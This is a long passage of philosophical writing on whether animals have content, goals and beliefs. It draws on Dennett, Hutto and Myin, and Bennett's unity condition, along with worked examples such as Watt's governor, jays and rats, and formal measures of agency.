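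Kiverstein and Rietveld would add readiness for several actions at once. When a rabbit nibbling a carrot hears a rustle in the bushes, a nearby hole immediately attracts it more than the carrot does. The rabbit can switch so quickly because it was already prepared to use the hole. This comes closer to the goal-directed behaviour of the jay, which can change its route or its site and still end up with food. It also shows that the no-content view need not treat animals as acting only by reflex.

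Hutto and Myin accept that people have thoughts with content, and trace them to social practices, especially the practice of making claims about how things are regardless of what anyone says. They hold that people learning these practices start with ur-intentionality, which lacks content. Their account might otherwise seem circular, because learning a practice takes intelligence, and if all intelligence involved content, the practice could not be the source of content. Slors explains ur-intentionality with a phrase from the philosopher Jesse Prinz, that organisms are "set up to be set off" by things. Evolution sets a frog up to respond to flies, and people set one another up to respond to rules, tools and words.

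Critics doubt that this is enough. Rowlands (2015), in *Hard Problems of Intentionality*, argues that Hutto and Satne provide no way of getting from ur-intentionality to content, and Evan Thompson calls Hutto and Myin's version a proposal for an account rather than an account. Part of the difficulty is that social training explains conformity better than it explains truth. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier believed there was a planet between Mercury and the Sun, and he would still have been wrong if every astronomer had been trained to agree with him. Hutto and Myin recognise this difference, since they require that claims be judged by how things are, not by what people say. But they still have to explain how creatures without content could begin to hold one another to that standard.

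### Who interprets the interpreter?

Hutto and Satne also accuse Dennett of circularity. He says we can find beliefs only by taking the intentional stance. But taking the stance towards a jay seems to require thoughts about what the jay believes, and these thoughts have content themselves. If content exists only for an interpreter, the interpreter's thoughts would need a second interpreter to have content, the second interpreter's thoughts would need a third, and so on.

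The charge in this form does not succeed against Dennett's later view. He held that the pattern in a believer's behaviour is there whether or not anybody notices it, so an interpreter can have beliefs without being interpreted by anyone. But Slors has a version that is harder to answer. If we understand the word "belief" only through the intentional stance, we can't use "belief" to explain what taking the stance is. Dennett's recipe uses it this way, because the predictor has to work out what the system ought to believe.

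Slors proposes two repairs based on Hutto and Satne's work. He first bases the reality of belief on ur-intentionality rather than on patterns alone, which many philosophers still do not find real enough. Someone who holds out a hand to a stranger has learned from other people to respond in this way, and her readiness to do so is a fact about her, however anyone describes it. "She believes that she ought to shake hands" describes this readiness, and Slors denies that the belief is a separate part of the machinery that moves her arm. The description depends on there being people who describe one another in this way.

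His other repair is to treat the intentional stance as a social skill. Taking the stance means taking part in the human practice of explaining one another with words such as "believe" and "want". We could in principle describe what people do when they use these words, and how they learned to do it, without assuming that we already understand belief. This removes the circularity, but it means only humans can take the stance.

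Dennett thought that many other mammals and some birds also take the intentional stance. Slors can reply that jays, an apparent example because they move their food to keep it from competitors, only track what a competitor has registered, in Butterfill and Apperly's sense. Dennett said that many creatures can tell an animal's movement from the rustling of leaves, and he treated anticipating what the animal will do next as a further ability. Slors would have to say that much of this anticipation does not require the intentional stance either.

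The repairs preserve the stance as an account of human belief but make it much less general. Ur-intentionality gives a belief report something to describe, but as the frog example shows, it can't determine which of several reports is correct. And if belief depends on a shared way of life, a jay or a chess computer has beliefs only in an extended sense, whereas Dennett wanted one standard for humans, animals and machines. The stance did not need these repairs as a method of prediction, since a player can predict a computer's next move without an account of what makes her own thoughts meaningful.

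### An engine that regulates its own speed

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a system can control something without using representations. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines in the late eighteenth century.

Early steam engines sped up when the load became lighter or the steam pressure rose, which was a problem in a cotton mill. Watt's governor is a vertical spindle that the engine turns, with two hinged arms that each have a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. The arms are linked to the valve that admits steam, so they close it a little as they rise, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

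In a simplified governor, with arms of length *l* turning steadily at ω radians per second, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the arms are 30 cm long, they settle at about 34° at 60 turns a minute, 53° at 70 and 62° at 80. Below about 55 turns a minute they hang straight down.

Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with one that works by calculation. This second governor would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve and then move it. It would contain a symbol for the engine's speed. Watt's governor does the same job without symbols or these steps.

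One could object that the angle of the arms represents the speed. Van Gelder replied that the two correspond neatly only when the engine is running steadily. The rest of the time, the arms move according to an equation like this one:

d²θ/dt² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

The first term on the right is the outward push from the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity and the third is friction, whose strength is r. The speed ω also changes, at a rate that depends on the valve and therefore on θ. The arms and the engine affect each other continuously, so van Gelder thought it misleading to say that one simply stands for the other. He added that everything the governor does can be explained with the equations, without the concept of representation.

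The philosopher William Bechtel disagreed in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), arguing that models like van Gelder's still contain stand-ins for things outside the system. The valve has no direct contact with the flywheel, so the engine's speed affects it only through the angle of the arms. That angle therefore stands for the speed in a form the linkage can use. Bechtel also explains what the arms are for, which is easy to miss in the equations.

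Suppose that rust jams the governor's arms at 53° while the engine speeds up to 80 turns a minute. The valve stays where it would be at 70. Bechtel could say that the arms now misrepresent the speed, and van Gelder could say that they are stuck, but both would predict the same behaviour and recommend the same repair. Bechtel is right that the governor has a stand-in, if a stand-in is a part that varies with the speed and that the machine uses because it varies in this way. Hutto and Myin could accept this kind of stand-in, because it has a function but no truth conditions.

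However, the governor is a poor model for the jay. Its arms respond to a spindle that the engine is turning at that moment, whereas a jay that returns after a day is responding to something that happened yesterday, and to a peanut that may no longer be there. Van Gelder's example shows that a system can keep returning to one outcome without storing information, but not that an animal could find hidden food this way.

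### A song learned months earlier

Birdsong is a better test because the bird has to retain something. In a discussion of Hutto and Myin's post on ur-intentionality, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson describes how a young songbird learns by listening to an adult. It may then go for months before it starts to sing, clumsily at first, and it gradually comes to match the adult's song by listening to itself. A bird that is deaf by the time it starts to sing never gets the song right. Thomson concludes that the bird must have stored a representation of the adult's song and must be using it to correct its own singing. He adds that some of the bird's brain cells respond to a recording of the song even before it can sing well.

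Myin replies that hearing the adult changed the young bird's brain in a way that affects how the bird later learns to sing. The altered brain corresponds in structure to the song, but Myin calls this "specificity without specification" and sees no need to describe it as storing and retrieving information. This fits the claim in *Evolving Enactivism* that nerve cells respond to local signals, while evolution and learning have coordinated those responses with events outside the animal. Thomson answers that systematic covariation *is* information, though he agrees that it becomes a representation only when it has a function in controlling behaviour.

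They agree about the biology, and the bird's self-correction does not settle how to describe it. The bird compares its singing with what it retained, but does not check what it retained against the adult's song. If it had retained the song with one note too low, it would practise until it sang that note too low, and would then detect no error. We could call its memory wrong because we can compare its song with the adult's, but Myin could say that learning had produced an unusual bird.

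A jay that stops digging at site three after several empty holes is a stronger case for content, because it changes what it has stored when that information doesn't match the world. Hutto and Myin would treat this, too, as one response replacing another. They can describe any single episode this way, but researchers still need to distinguish an animal with bad information from one that has lost interest in the food, and calling both a failure to reach the target obscures the difference.

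Kiverstein and Rietveld warn that many who work on animal behaviour would find it hard to accept that animals have no beliefs or desires, hopes or fears. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, argues that cognitive science also depends on a kind of representational content that falls short of belief and desire, and that Hutto and Satne leave no room for it. Researchers might miss such content when explaining perception because, as Roberts points out, if seeing has no content, it is difficult to say how an illusion differs from seeing things as they are. Hutto and Myin allow that things can look a certain way to an animal, but not that the way they look can be incorrect.

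These objections show that content is useful in research, but not that animals have it. However, Hutto and Myin also rely on usefulness when they argue that content adds nothing to the explanation of a frog's behaviour, so they should accept evidence that it adds something elsewhere. Evan Thompson suggests another way to avoid their conclusion. He agrees that basic cognition involves no inner representations, but thinks it can still have content, because a thing can appear to an animal in a particular way, given its needs and abilities. On his view, the site could appear to a hungry jay as a place to dig without anything in the jay's head representing it.

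### What "stored information" can still mean

Someone who takes the mind-neutral stance cannot simply stay out of this dispute, because "stored information" so often suggests something that can be true or false. Dennett's small step from information to belief depended on including misinformation. If Hutto and Myin are right, a researcher can safely say that a jay has stored information only if this means that some lasting state of the bird covaries with where it buried its food. *Radicalizing Enactivism* allows that animals are sensitive to information in this sense, but denies that they pick up and process informational contents.

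Without appealing to content, the researcher can still say much of what she wanted to say. The 1.15 bits in the jay's memory always measured covariation. To predict where the jay will dig, she also has to say what the memory state makes it do, as the example of the damaged memory showed. She can then predict that a hungry jay in the state that usually follows burying food at site three will dig there, even if somebody has taken the peanut.

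If a jay's memory led it to a site where it had never buried anything, a researcher who explains behaviour without content could not call the memory false. She could say only that the usual correlation had failed. This is a small loss when the explanation covers one jay looking for one peanut. Bennett's concept of registration would need more rewriting, because an animal registers *that* an action will bring food, and this can be false. The researcher would have to replace the "that" clause with a description of the conditions in which the animal acquired the state and the actions it leads to. The description would get longer with each new use the animal made of the same information.

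She can be this careful without accepting the argument. If she uses "information" to mean covariation, she leaves open whether the jay's state also has content. If she said there was *only* covariation, she would be siding with Hutto and Myin.

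## When a goal explains something the mechanism does not

A researcher can describe a jay by its goal and the stored state that guides its digging without mentioning mental content. But the digging also consists of muscle contractions, each with a physical cause. Chemical explanations apply to far more things than explanations by goals do, and they can be more precise, so Bennett asks why we shouldn't always prefer them. He doesn't think it is enough to answer that we may talk about people, thermostats and lecterns however we like.

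### Three possible justifications

We would clearly need goals to explain behaviour if physical explanations sometimes failed. On what Bennett calls the Cartesian view, thoughts and wants can explain some animal movements that chemistry cannot. Bennett thinks the actual world is not like that.

A more modest justification for citing a goal is that we often don't know the chemical explanation. This is true of the jay, but it makes the goal a stopgap. Each discovery about the bird's brain would leave less for the goal to explain, and Dennett's Martian, who can calculate every movement, would not need it.

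Bennett argues that explaining behaviour by goals would be justified even if we knew all the chemistry, because goals group behaviour in a way that chemistry does not. Suppose a fox stalks one rabbit it has seen, digs for another it can smell and waits outside a burrow where it has heard a third. A physiologist could explain each hunt, but would probably find nothing common to all three that was not also present when the fox fled from a dog. The explanation "it was after a rabbit" covers all three hunts. It also lets us predict that the fox will go after the next rabbit, even if we can't say how. Bennett accepts that each hunt, taken separately, has a deeper physical explanation, which is preferable if other things are equal.

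### The unity condition

Bennett turns this justification into a requirement, the unity condition. We may explain a system's behaviour by a goal only if there is a class of episodes such that

1. in every episode, the system did what it did because it thought this was the way to get a certain kind of result, G, and
2. no single mechanistic generalisation covers the whole class.

A thermostat meets the first requirement, if we are generous about "thought", but not the second. We can say that it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The rule about the switch covers everything that the goal covers, and we can explain why the rule holds without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett holds that the goal explanation is false in such a case.

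Suppose somebody connects the thermostat's switch to an air conditioner, so that closing the switch cools the room. On a cold night the switch still closes, and the room gets colder. Someone could still attribute the goal of warming the room to the thermostat by adding that it registers closing the switch as a way to do so. But together the goal and this addition would predict exactly what the rule about the switch predicts, in this case and every other.

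A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue is a less obvious case. It seems to want the fly and to think that flicking out its tongue will get it. But suppose we discover that one fairly simple mechanism controls the whole performance. The fly's distance determines when the tongue moves, and the fly's position determines the direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes the naturalness of that response as evidence for the unity condition. The tongue can move in many directions, but the chameleon still fails the condition because Bennett counts movements that differ only in a few settings as products of one mechanism.

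The condition is a matter of degree. Bennett thinks that a mechanistic account is probably still better if it needs two or three generalisations to explain what one goal explains. If the goal unites the effects of thousands of mechanisms, he thinks it is clearly legitimate. In many cases in between, he thinks we may attribute the goal but that it is not a very good explanation.

Dennett is more tolerant of thermostats. As Bennett summarises his view, the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65 and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature. Such remarks infuriate some readers, but not Bennett, because the thermostat illustrates very simply how information and a goal combine to produce an action. He and Dennett disagree about whether the attribution is true. Dennett disqualified the lectern because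 attributing beliefs to it added no predictive power. By that standard, the thermostat is a believer only for people who don't know the rule about the switch. Someone who knows only that it keeps the room at 68 can predict that the heating will come on tonight, but this is the justification from ignorance, which no longer applies once she learns the rule.

### Vary the cue, then vary the movement

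Suppose an animal climbs a tree whenever a leopard is nearby. We could explain this by a goal, escaping from leopards, or by a climbing reflex triggered by a certain smell. In his 1983 reply to Dennett, Bennett explains how to choose between these explanations.

The two explanations group the animal's situations and responses differently. The reflex explanation groups inputs by *sensory kind*, such as a smell that a chemist could define, and outputs by *motor kind*, such as a movement of particular muscles. The goal explanation groups inputs by *evidential kind*. A smell, a growl and a spotted tail may have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a leopard. It groups outputs by their results, so climbing, hiding and swimming away belong together because they all tend to get the animal out of the leopard's reach.

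If the only leopards we observe are ones that the animal can smell, near trees that it can climb, both explanations fit. We therefore have to find or create situations in which the cue is different or climbing is no use:

| Situation | Reflex: this smell leads to climbing | Goal: escaping from leopards |
|---|---|---|
| The smell, with a safe tree nearby | climbs | climbs |
| A growl but no smell, with a safe tree nearby | does nothing special | climbs |
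| The smell, with the leopard visible in the only tree | climbs | runs or hides |
| The smell from a cloth, on many days, and never a leopard | goes on climbing | may learn to ignore the cloth |

If the animal behaves as the last column predicts, the generalisation about leopards holds in cases where the one about the smell fails, and we have some justification for attributing the goal. If the smell always makes it climb and nothing else does, we should not attribute the goal. Bennett adds that it makes no difference whether the reflex is innate or trained. He also allows the animal some trials to learn new signs of leopards and new ways of escaping, so early failures need not count against attributing the goal.

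Whether the inputs belong to one sensory kind depends on the animal's senses, not ours. If frightened animals all give off one smell and another animal detects it every time, that animal is responding to a single sensory kind, even if we notice different signs of fear, such as trembling, a crouch or a sudden silence. A researcher who varied only the signs she could see and hear would have left the smell unchanged.

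A researcher could vary the jay's evidence by letting it bury a peanut one day and watch another bird bury one the next. She could vary its movement by covering the site, so the jay had to lift a lid instead of digging. The experiments with powdered food have already varied its goal.

This test also resolves a worry Dennett had about method. He thought that behaviour an animal repeats often is likely to be instinct or habit, so the best evidence of intelligence comes from novel acts, which scientists hear about as anecdotes. He suggested either collecting enough anecdotes to make luck an implausible explanation or provoking novel acts in controlled conditions. Bennett replies that researchers need regularities in either case, because we can conclude little from an episode that fits no generalisation about the animal. He thinks they should look for regularities in how the animal responds to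 evidence. Such a regularity can cover episodes involving different smells and movements, so a list of those episodes looks like a collection of anecdotes. Controlled conditions make these regularities easier to find, but a patient observer could also find them by watching.

### Three objections

According to Bennett, the American philosopher Donald Davidson took the unity condition to mean that an animal could lose its goals because of a discovery. The chameleon would have the goal of catching flies until a physiologist found the mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett answers that whether a goal explanation is legitimate depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anybody knows about it. If the physiologist is right, the goal explanation was already wrong before the discovery.

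The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal might have only one way of catching flies and still catch them because it wanted them. Bennett thinks this description could fit two animals. One, like the chameleon, makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. Bennett sees no strong reason to say that this animal has a goal, and would think worse of his theory if it implied that the animal had one. The other makes the same movement in response to many different kinds of evidence that a fly is within reach. This animal does seem to pursue flies, but it also satisfies the unity condition, because nothing mechanistic unites its inputs. The opposite arrangement, in which one simple stimulus leads to many different movements, each suited to the occasion, would be impossible, because the animal could not tell which movement was needed.

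Peacocke's objection and Bennett's reply both appeal to intuition. Nothing in the reply will change the mind of someone who feels sure that the first animal wants its fly. But she would still have to say what the want explains that the single mechanism does not, which is the question Bennett began with.

A third objection is that we know too little about nervous systems to be confident that any animal satisfies the condition. Bennett thinks that variety in behaviour is good evidence that an animal does. An animal that gets food by running, dodging, climbing, digging, swimming and keeping still, in response to many kinds of sight, smell and sound, uses many muscles, and uses some of them in different ways. One simple mechanism could not credibly account for all of this.

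The reply implies that anything with a goal must contain a great many mechanisms. Descartes argued that a machine could never behave as reason makes us behave, because it would need a separate organ for each kind of situation. Bennett agrees that it would need a separate mechanism for each, but sees no reason why a brain could not contain them. Descartes did not know how small the working parts of a brain are, and Bennett suspects he also overlooked that two mechanisms could share most of their parts.

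### A pattern that is not a coincidence

A large collection of mechanisms creates another problem for Bennett, because the collection might be an accident. He imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments are based on wards. "Joe hates cities with wards" is true and groups his hatreds, but it doesn't explain any of them or give us reason to expect that he will hate the next such city he visits.

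An animal's behaviour could satisfy the unity condition in the same empty way. Bennett therefore adds that a goal explains behaviour only if knowing some of the ways an animal gets G entitles us to predict others. A common cause for all the mechanisms isn't sufficient, because if one extremely unlikely mutation gave an animal twenty ways of getting food that its parents lacked, finding nineteen of them would be no evidence for the twentieth.

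The cause has to explain why the animal has so many mechanisms *that get food*. Evolution explains this, since natural selection kept those mechanisms because they got food and is likely to have kept others for the same reason. Learning also explains it, since an animal that seeks food and learns from experience will probably use whatever new signs and methods have worked for it. The two explanations support slightly different predictions. We can expect an evolved response without knowing anything about this animal's past, provided that many of its ancestors met the situation. A learned response requires that the animal itself has met the situation, or one from which it could generalise.

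Bennett arrived at this requirement by correcting a mistake. In *Linguistic Behaviour* he had described a lake whose behaviour preserved the local wildlife, and had said that it lacked a goal only because a simple mechanism explained what it did. Readers objected that this could not be the whole reason, and he later agreed. Even if a hundred mechanisms had been at work in the lake, it would still have been a coincidence that they all protected wildlife.

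The added requirement is an answer to the suspicion that a goal only summarises behaviour we can already explain with physics. The fox's goal gives us reason to expect a kind of hunt that nobody has yet observed, which a summary of the hunts we have seen would not do.

### What a goal saves

The unity condition doesn't measure how much we gain by describing an animal in terms of a goal. We can estimate this by comparing the lengths of descriptions, as in Dennett's test for real patterns. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

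Suppose an animal can be in any of 1,000 situations and has 8 possible actions. Specifying one action takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so a table of its action in every situation takes 3,000 bits.

Suppose also that in 950 of the situations it does whatever would best achieve one particular goal, out of 32 that we are prepared to consider. A description in terms of the goal then has three parts:

- naming the goal: log₂ 32 = 5 bits
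- marking the 50 exceptions: 1,000 × (−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95) ≈ 286 bits
- giving the action in each exception, out of the other seven: 50 × log₂ 7 ≈ 140 bits

The total is about 430 bits, a seventh of the length of the table. If the animal had acted at random, it would have chosen the best action only one time in eight. The same calculation, with 875 exceptions, would then give 3,005 bits, which is 5 bits longer than the table because naming the goal takes 5 bits and saves none.

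But to use the short description, we have to work out which action would best achieve the goal. This takes a planner, meaning a procedure for choosing actions, and a map of where each action leads. If the planner and the map together take more than about 2,570 bits, the table is shorter. The map alone could easily exceed that. In a world without regularities, we would have to list the result of each of 8 actions in each of 1,000 situations. At about 10 bits per result, the list would take nearly 80,000 bits.

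Describing behaviour by its goal therefore saves space only if the world is regular enough for a short map, or if we can reuse the map. Suppose the planner and map take 5,000 bits. With one goal, the description takes 5,430 bits, which is longer than the table. If the animal also seeks water when it is thirsty, we need a second table, and the two tables together take 6,000 bits. A second goal with as many exceptions as the first adds only 430 bits to the goal description, bringing it to 5,860. The saving grows with each further goal, and a researcher who already has a map of the animal's surroundings saves space from the first goal.

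A table is also easy to improve on without mentioning a goal. If the animal turned right in 950 of the 1,000 situations, we could write "turns right" in 3 bits and list the exceptions as before, for a total of about 429 bits without a planner or a map. Saving space is therefore not in itself a sign of a goal. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) discusses the idea that something whose behaviour fits a short formula is not an agent. This works for the animal that keeps turning right, but "it does whatever gets it food" is short too. On Bennett's condition, a short formula rules out a goal if it mentions only stimuli and movements.

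Describing a thermostat by its goal takes more bits than listing its responses to temperature. We can divide the temperatures into three bands (up to 66 degrees, between 66 and 70, and from 70 up) and give the thermostat three possible actions: closing the switch, opening it or leaving it alone. The complete table takes 3 × log₂ 3 ≈ 4.8 bits, slightly less than the 5 bits needed to name one goal out of 32. The table also needs the two temperatures that separate the bands, but the goal needs two numbers as well, the target of 68 and the permitted error of 2. Adding a planner and a map would only make the goal description longer.

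### Agents, devices and a mouse

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this kind of comparison quantitative. It calls a system a device if we describe it by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. Any physical system can be described either way, so the paper calculates how strongly the system's behaviour supports one description over the other.

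Their example is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description assumes that its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square ahead. There are 4 possible last moves and 6 things that can be ahead, which makes 24 combinations and more than 10¹⁴ possible sets of rules. The agent description assumes that it is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional wrong moves. Both descriptions start with a probability of one half, and Bayes's theorem then gives

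P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed moves on the agent description and D is their probability on the device description. The published figures give these results, with the odds rounded:

| What the triangle did | Better description |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device, by over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | device, by over 10 million to 1 |
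| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device, by about 12 to 1 |

The triangle that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon is more clearly an agent than the one that went straight to the magenta balloon. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so simple reactions were unlikely to get the triangle there, even by a poor route. The result for random movement is less informative than it looks, because both descriptions fit the moves badly, though the device description fits them less badly.

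In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description is better if the agent description allows only one goal for the whole journey, but the agent description is much better if it allows occasional changes of goal. An observer who allowed a jay only one goal would have the same trouble when it stopped looking for food and flew off to drink.

Orseau and colleagues point out that a system can be best described as an agent even if it only reacts. One of the networks in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it consists mostly of a huge list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short. They describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge" because its two descriptions are about equally simple. Bennett would choose the mechanical description in such a case.

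The results depend on which goals the observer allows. The four permitted goals were all balloons, so the calculation did not include the goal of avoiding walls, which might seem to explain the triangle that turned at every wall. The results also depend on how the planner is counted. A sufficiently long device description could include a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than writing out both. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time, including the time spent planning. But almost anything may then look like an agent, because agents receive no penalty for planning, so the penalty for specifying a goal has to be increased to compensate.

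MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a different measure, partly because they want to detect goals in AI systems. It also builds on Dennett's intentional stance. Imagine a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, which moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that uses the goal is that the mouse will go towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. They score each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the score for guessing:

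(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats (one bit), and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident, though the paper mentions that this score could be given a minus sign. A system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect.

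This measure compares the goal with guessing, while the unity condition compares it with the best mechanistic explanation. A mouse that turned towards the cheese by a single reflex would therefore get the highest score, as would a thermostat that always put its switch in the best position. The score shows how well a goal predicts behaviour, but we need a further comparison to find out whether a simple mechanism would predict it equally well.

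Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid without cheese, where searching for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering because no route leads to any. Similarly, nothing the robbed jay does on that visit can get it the peanut, so a model of that visit alone would give its digging a score of 0 for the goal of eating the peanut. Bennett's law avoids this result because it relates the digging to what the jay registers. A measure could do the same by scoring the bird's choices against a model in which the peanut is still at site three.

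Their other objections are harder to meet. A mouse that goes for the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. We can always form another candidate goal by adding a condition, and experiments can exclude only some of the candidates. Competition adds another difficulty. If one mouse sees another move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the methods that Rajcic and Søgaard discuss for this quickly require too much computation. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) likewise argues that we can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a frame of reference, and suggests that Dennett's stance could become a rule for choosing the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power.

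These arguments show that the observer has to choose a model and that different choices can give different answers, but not that the answer is up to her once she has chosen. If she predicts that the animal will flee from a growl as well as from a smell, she may turn out to be wrong.

### Beliefs that make anything optimal

Orseau and colleagues gave the triangle an accurate map and asked only about its goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) let the observer choose the system's beliefs as well. They ignore the system's internals and consider only how its outputs depend on its inputs. To attribute a mental state to the system, the observer describes an imaginary environment, which represents the system's beliefs about its surroundings, and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to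 succeed at least once in that environment, which need not resemble the real one.

Every system then has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, we can suppose a stone believes that nothing it does will affect its chance of success. Lying still is then optimal, because no other behaviour would be better.

McGregor and colleagues also prove that if a system never acts at random, there is always an attribution that makes its actual behaviour the *only* optimal one. The observer can suppose the system believes that any departure from this behaviour would permanently destroy its chance of success. The converse also holds. Random behaviour can never be the only optimal behaviour, because it is a mixture of different non-random behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each behaviour in it.

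This recipe gives the jay the belief that it will never eat again unless it hops twice to the left, digs at site three and then scratches its head. The belief makes the bird's behaviour perfectly rational, but we can't write it down until we know every movement it is supposed to explain. In the illustration above, it would contain the whole 3,000-bit table plus the goal. The belief explains the jay's behaviour no better than the lectern's supposed beliefs explain why the lectern stays put.

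Requiring such beliefs to change sensibly as new information arrives does not exclude any of them. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will still be permissible after the next input. The update follows Bayes's rule, except that the system also has to assume it has not yet succeeded. It needs to succeed only once, so its actions matter only if it hasn't done so already. They also show how to replace any permissible attribution with an equivalent one that updates in the ordinary way.

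They call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, and mention Orseau and colleagues' method as one that would have to overcome it. That method gives definite answers because it allows only four goals and supplies a map. The theorem shows how much those answers depend on the restrictions, but it doesn't make the answers wrong. Bennett's remedy for invented explanations is also a restriction, since it constrains beliefs and desires separately.

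McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which permissible attributions are better. They suspect the answer involves a system's limitations. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), includes an example based on a driver with no memory. Suppose he has to take the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he has one chance in four of taking the right one, the best anyone without a memory can do. His random behaviour makes sense given his goal, but only to an observer who has independent evidence that he can't remember.

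An observer who has such evidence about the jay, and has varied its cues and the movements it needs to make, can reasonably attribute a goal and registration to it. Bennett states the unity condition in terms of what a system *thinks*, but the weaker word "registers" would give the same predictions in the leopard test. An animal with enough separate evolved mechanisms could pass the first three rows of that test without ever learning anything. Bennett would hesitate to say that such an animal believed a leopard was nearby.

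The formal measures are no better at identifying belief. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both describe the same state of the jar, though a person could hold the first belief without the second. To justify attributing only one of them, we would need evidence of how the believer reasons, which an animal's repeated escapes from leopards need not provide.

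## What belief adds to a goal and stored information

If Bennett is right to hesitate over attributing belief to an animal that can't learn, belief must involve more than having a goal and acting on what one registers. Four features are likely candidates for what belief adds: beliefs can be wrong, they can present a thing under one description and not another, they combine freely with other beliefs, and some are about beliefs.

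Whether an animal has beliefs is a separate question from whether someone must attribute beliefs to it to predict its behaviour. A rat might have beliefs that researchers don't need to mention, and they might predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs it lacks. Experiments on rats and monkeys mostly concern what the animal has, while experiments on infants concern what an observer attributes.

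### Error and fineness of grain

Registrations, like beliefs, can be incorrect. In Butterfill and Apperly's version, the jay's registration of the peanut at site three became incorrect when somebody took the peanut. Hutto and Myin would say that nothing in the jay can be incorrect, but they would also deny that it has beliefs. The possibility of error is therefore no reason to prefer "believes" to "registers". Realising that one was wrong is a further ability that seems to require a belief about a belief.

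Fineness of grain is harder to account for, because registration in this sense doesn't distinguish site three from the site nearest the door if they are the same place. But an experimenter could turn the tray round so that site one is now nearest the door. If the jay then went to site one, it would evidently have used the door to find its way, whereas if it went to site three, it would have used something about the site itself. Researchers can therefore describe an animal's information more finely by finding out which features guide its search.

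Researchers can't always use an animal's behaviour to decide between two descriptions of its mind. Bennett imagines two researchers who disagree about an animal's grasp of numbers. One thinks that it has the concepts of one, two and three but not four. The other thinks that it also has the concept of four, but that some obstacle prevents it from using the concept for anything except comparing a group of four with another group. Both accounts predict the same behaviour. Bennett would choose the simpler one unless a good theory of how the animal's beliefs change gave a reason to include both the extra concept and the obstacle.

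For years he accepted the popular rule that researchers should always attribute the lowest mental capacity that fits, but he doesn't base this choice on it. He came to see the rule as useful advice for a planet where most minds happen to be simple, and bad advice if most goal-seeking animals were sophisticated thinkers.

A jay might also know one thing in two ways without connecting them, as Ava knew Venus by two names. Suppose it has learned to fear a rival's call but has never seen which bird makes it. It might move its food when it hears the rival behind a screen, but ignore the same bird in plain sight. We can't describe this as a simple relation between the jay and its rival, because there is only one rival. Bennett's registration allows for it, since an animal can register *that* the bird it hears is a thief without registering that the bird it sees is one. Fine grain therefore requires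 more than the simplest kind of registration, but it doesn't require belief.

### What a rat knows about its lever

Someone who believes there is cake in the cupboard can use the belief to get the cake, to avoid it or to tell a guest where it is. The belief can also combine with another, for example that the cake contains nuts. In 1981 Dickinson and Christopher Adams published experiments that tested whether rats can combine what they have learned on separate occasions.

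In one experiment, hungry rats pressed a lever to get one kind of food, while another kind arrived whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made the rats ill with lithium chloride after they had eaten one of these foods, until they rejected it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

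The final test included no food, so the rats couldn't have learned during it that pressing now brought something unpleasant. Illness alone can't explain the difference either, since the rats in both groups had been ill. If training had only strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing it, the two groups should have pressed equally. The result suggests that the rats had retained information about which food the lever produced, and that this information and their new dislike of the food together affected their behaviour.

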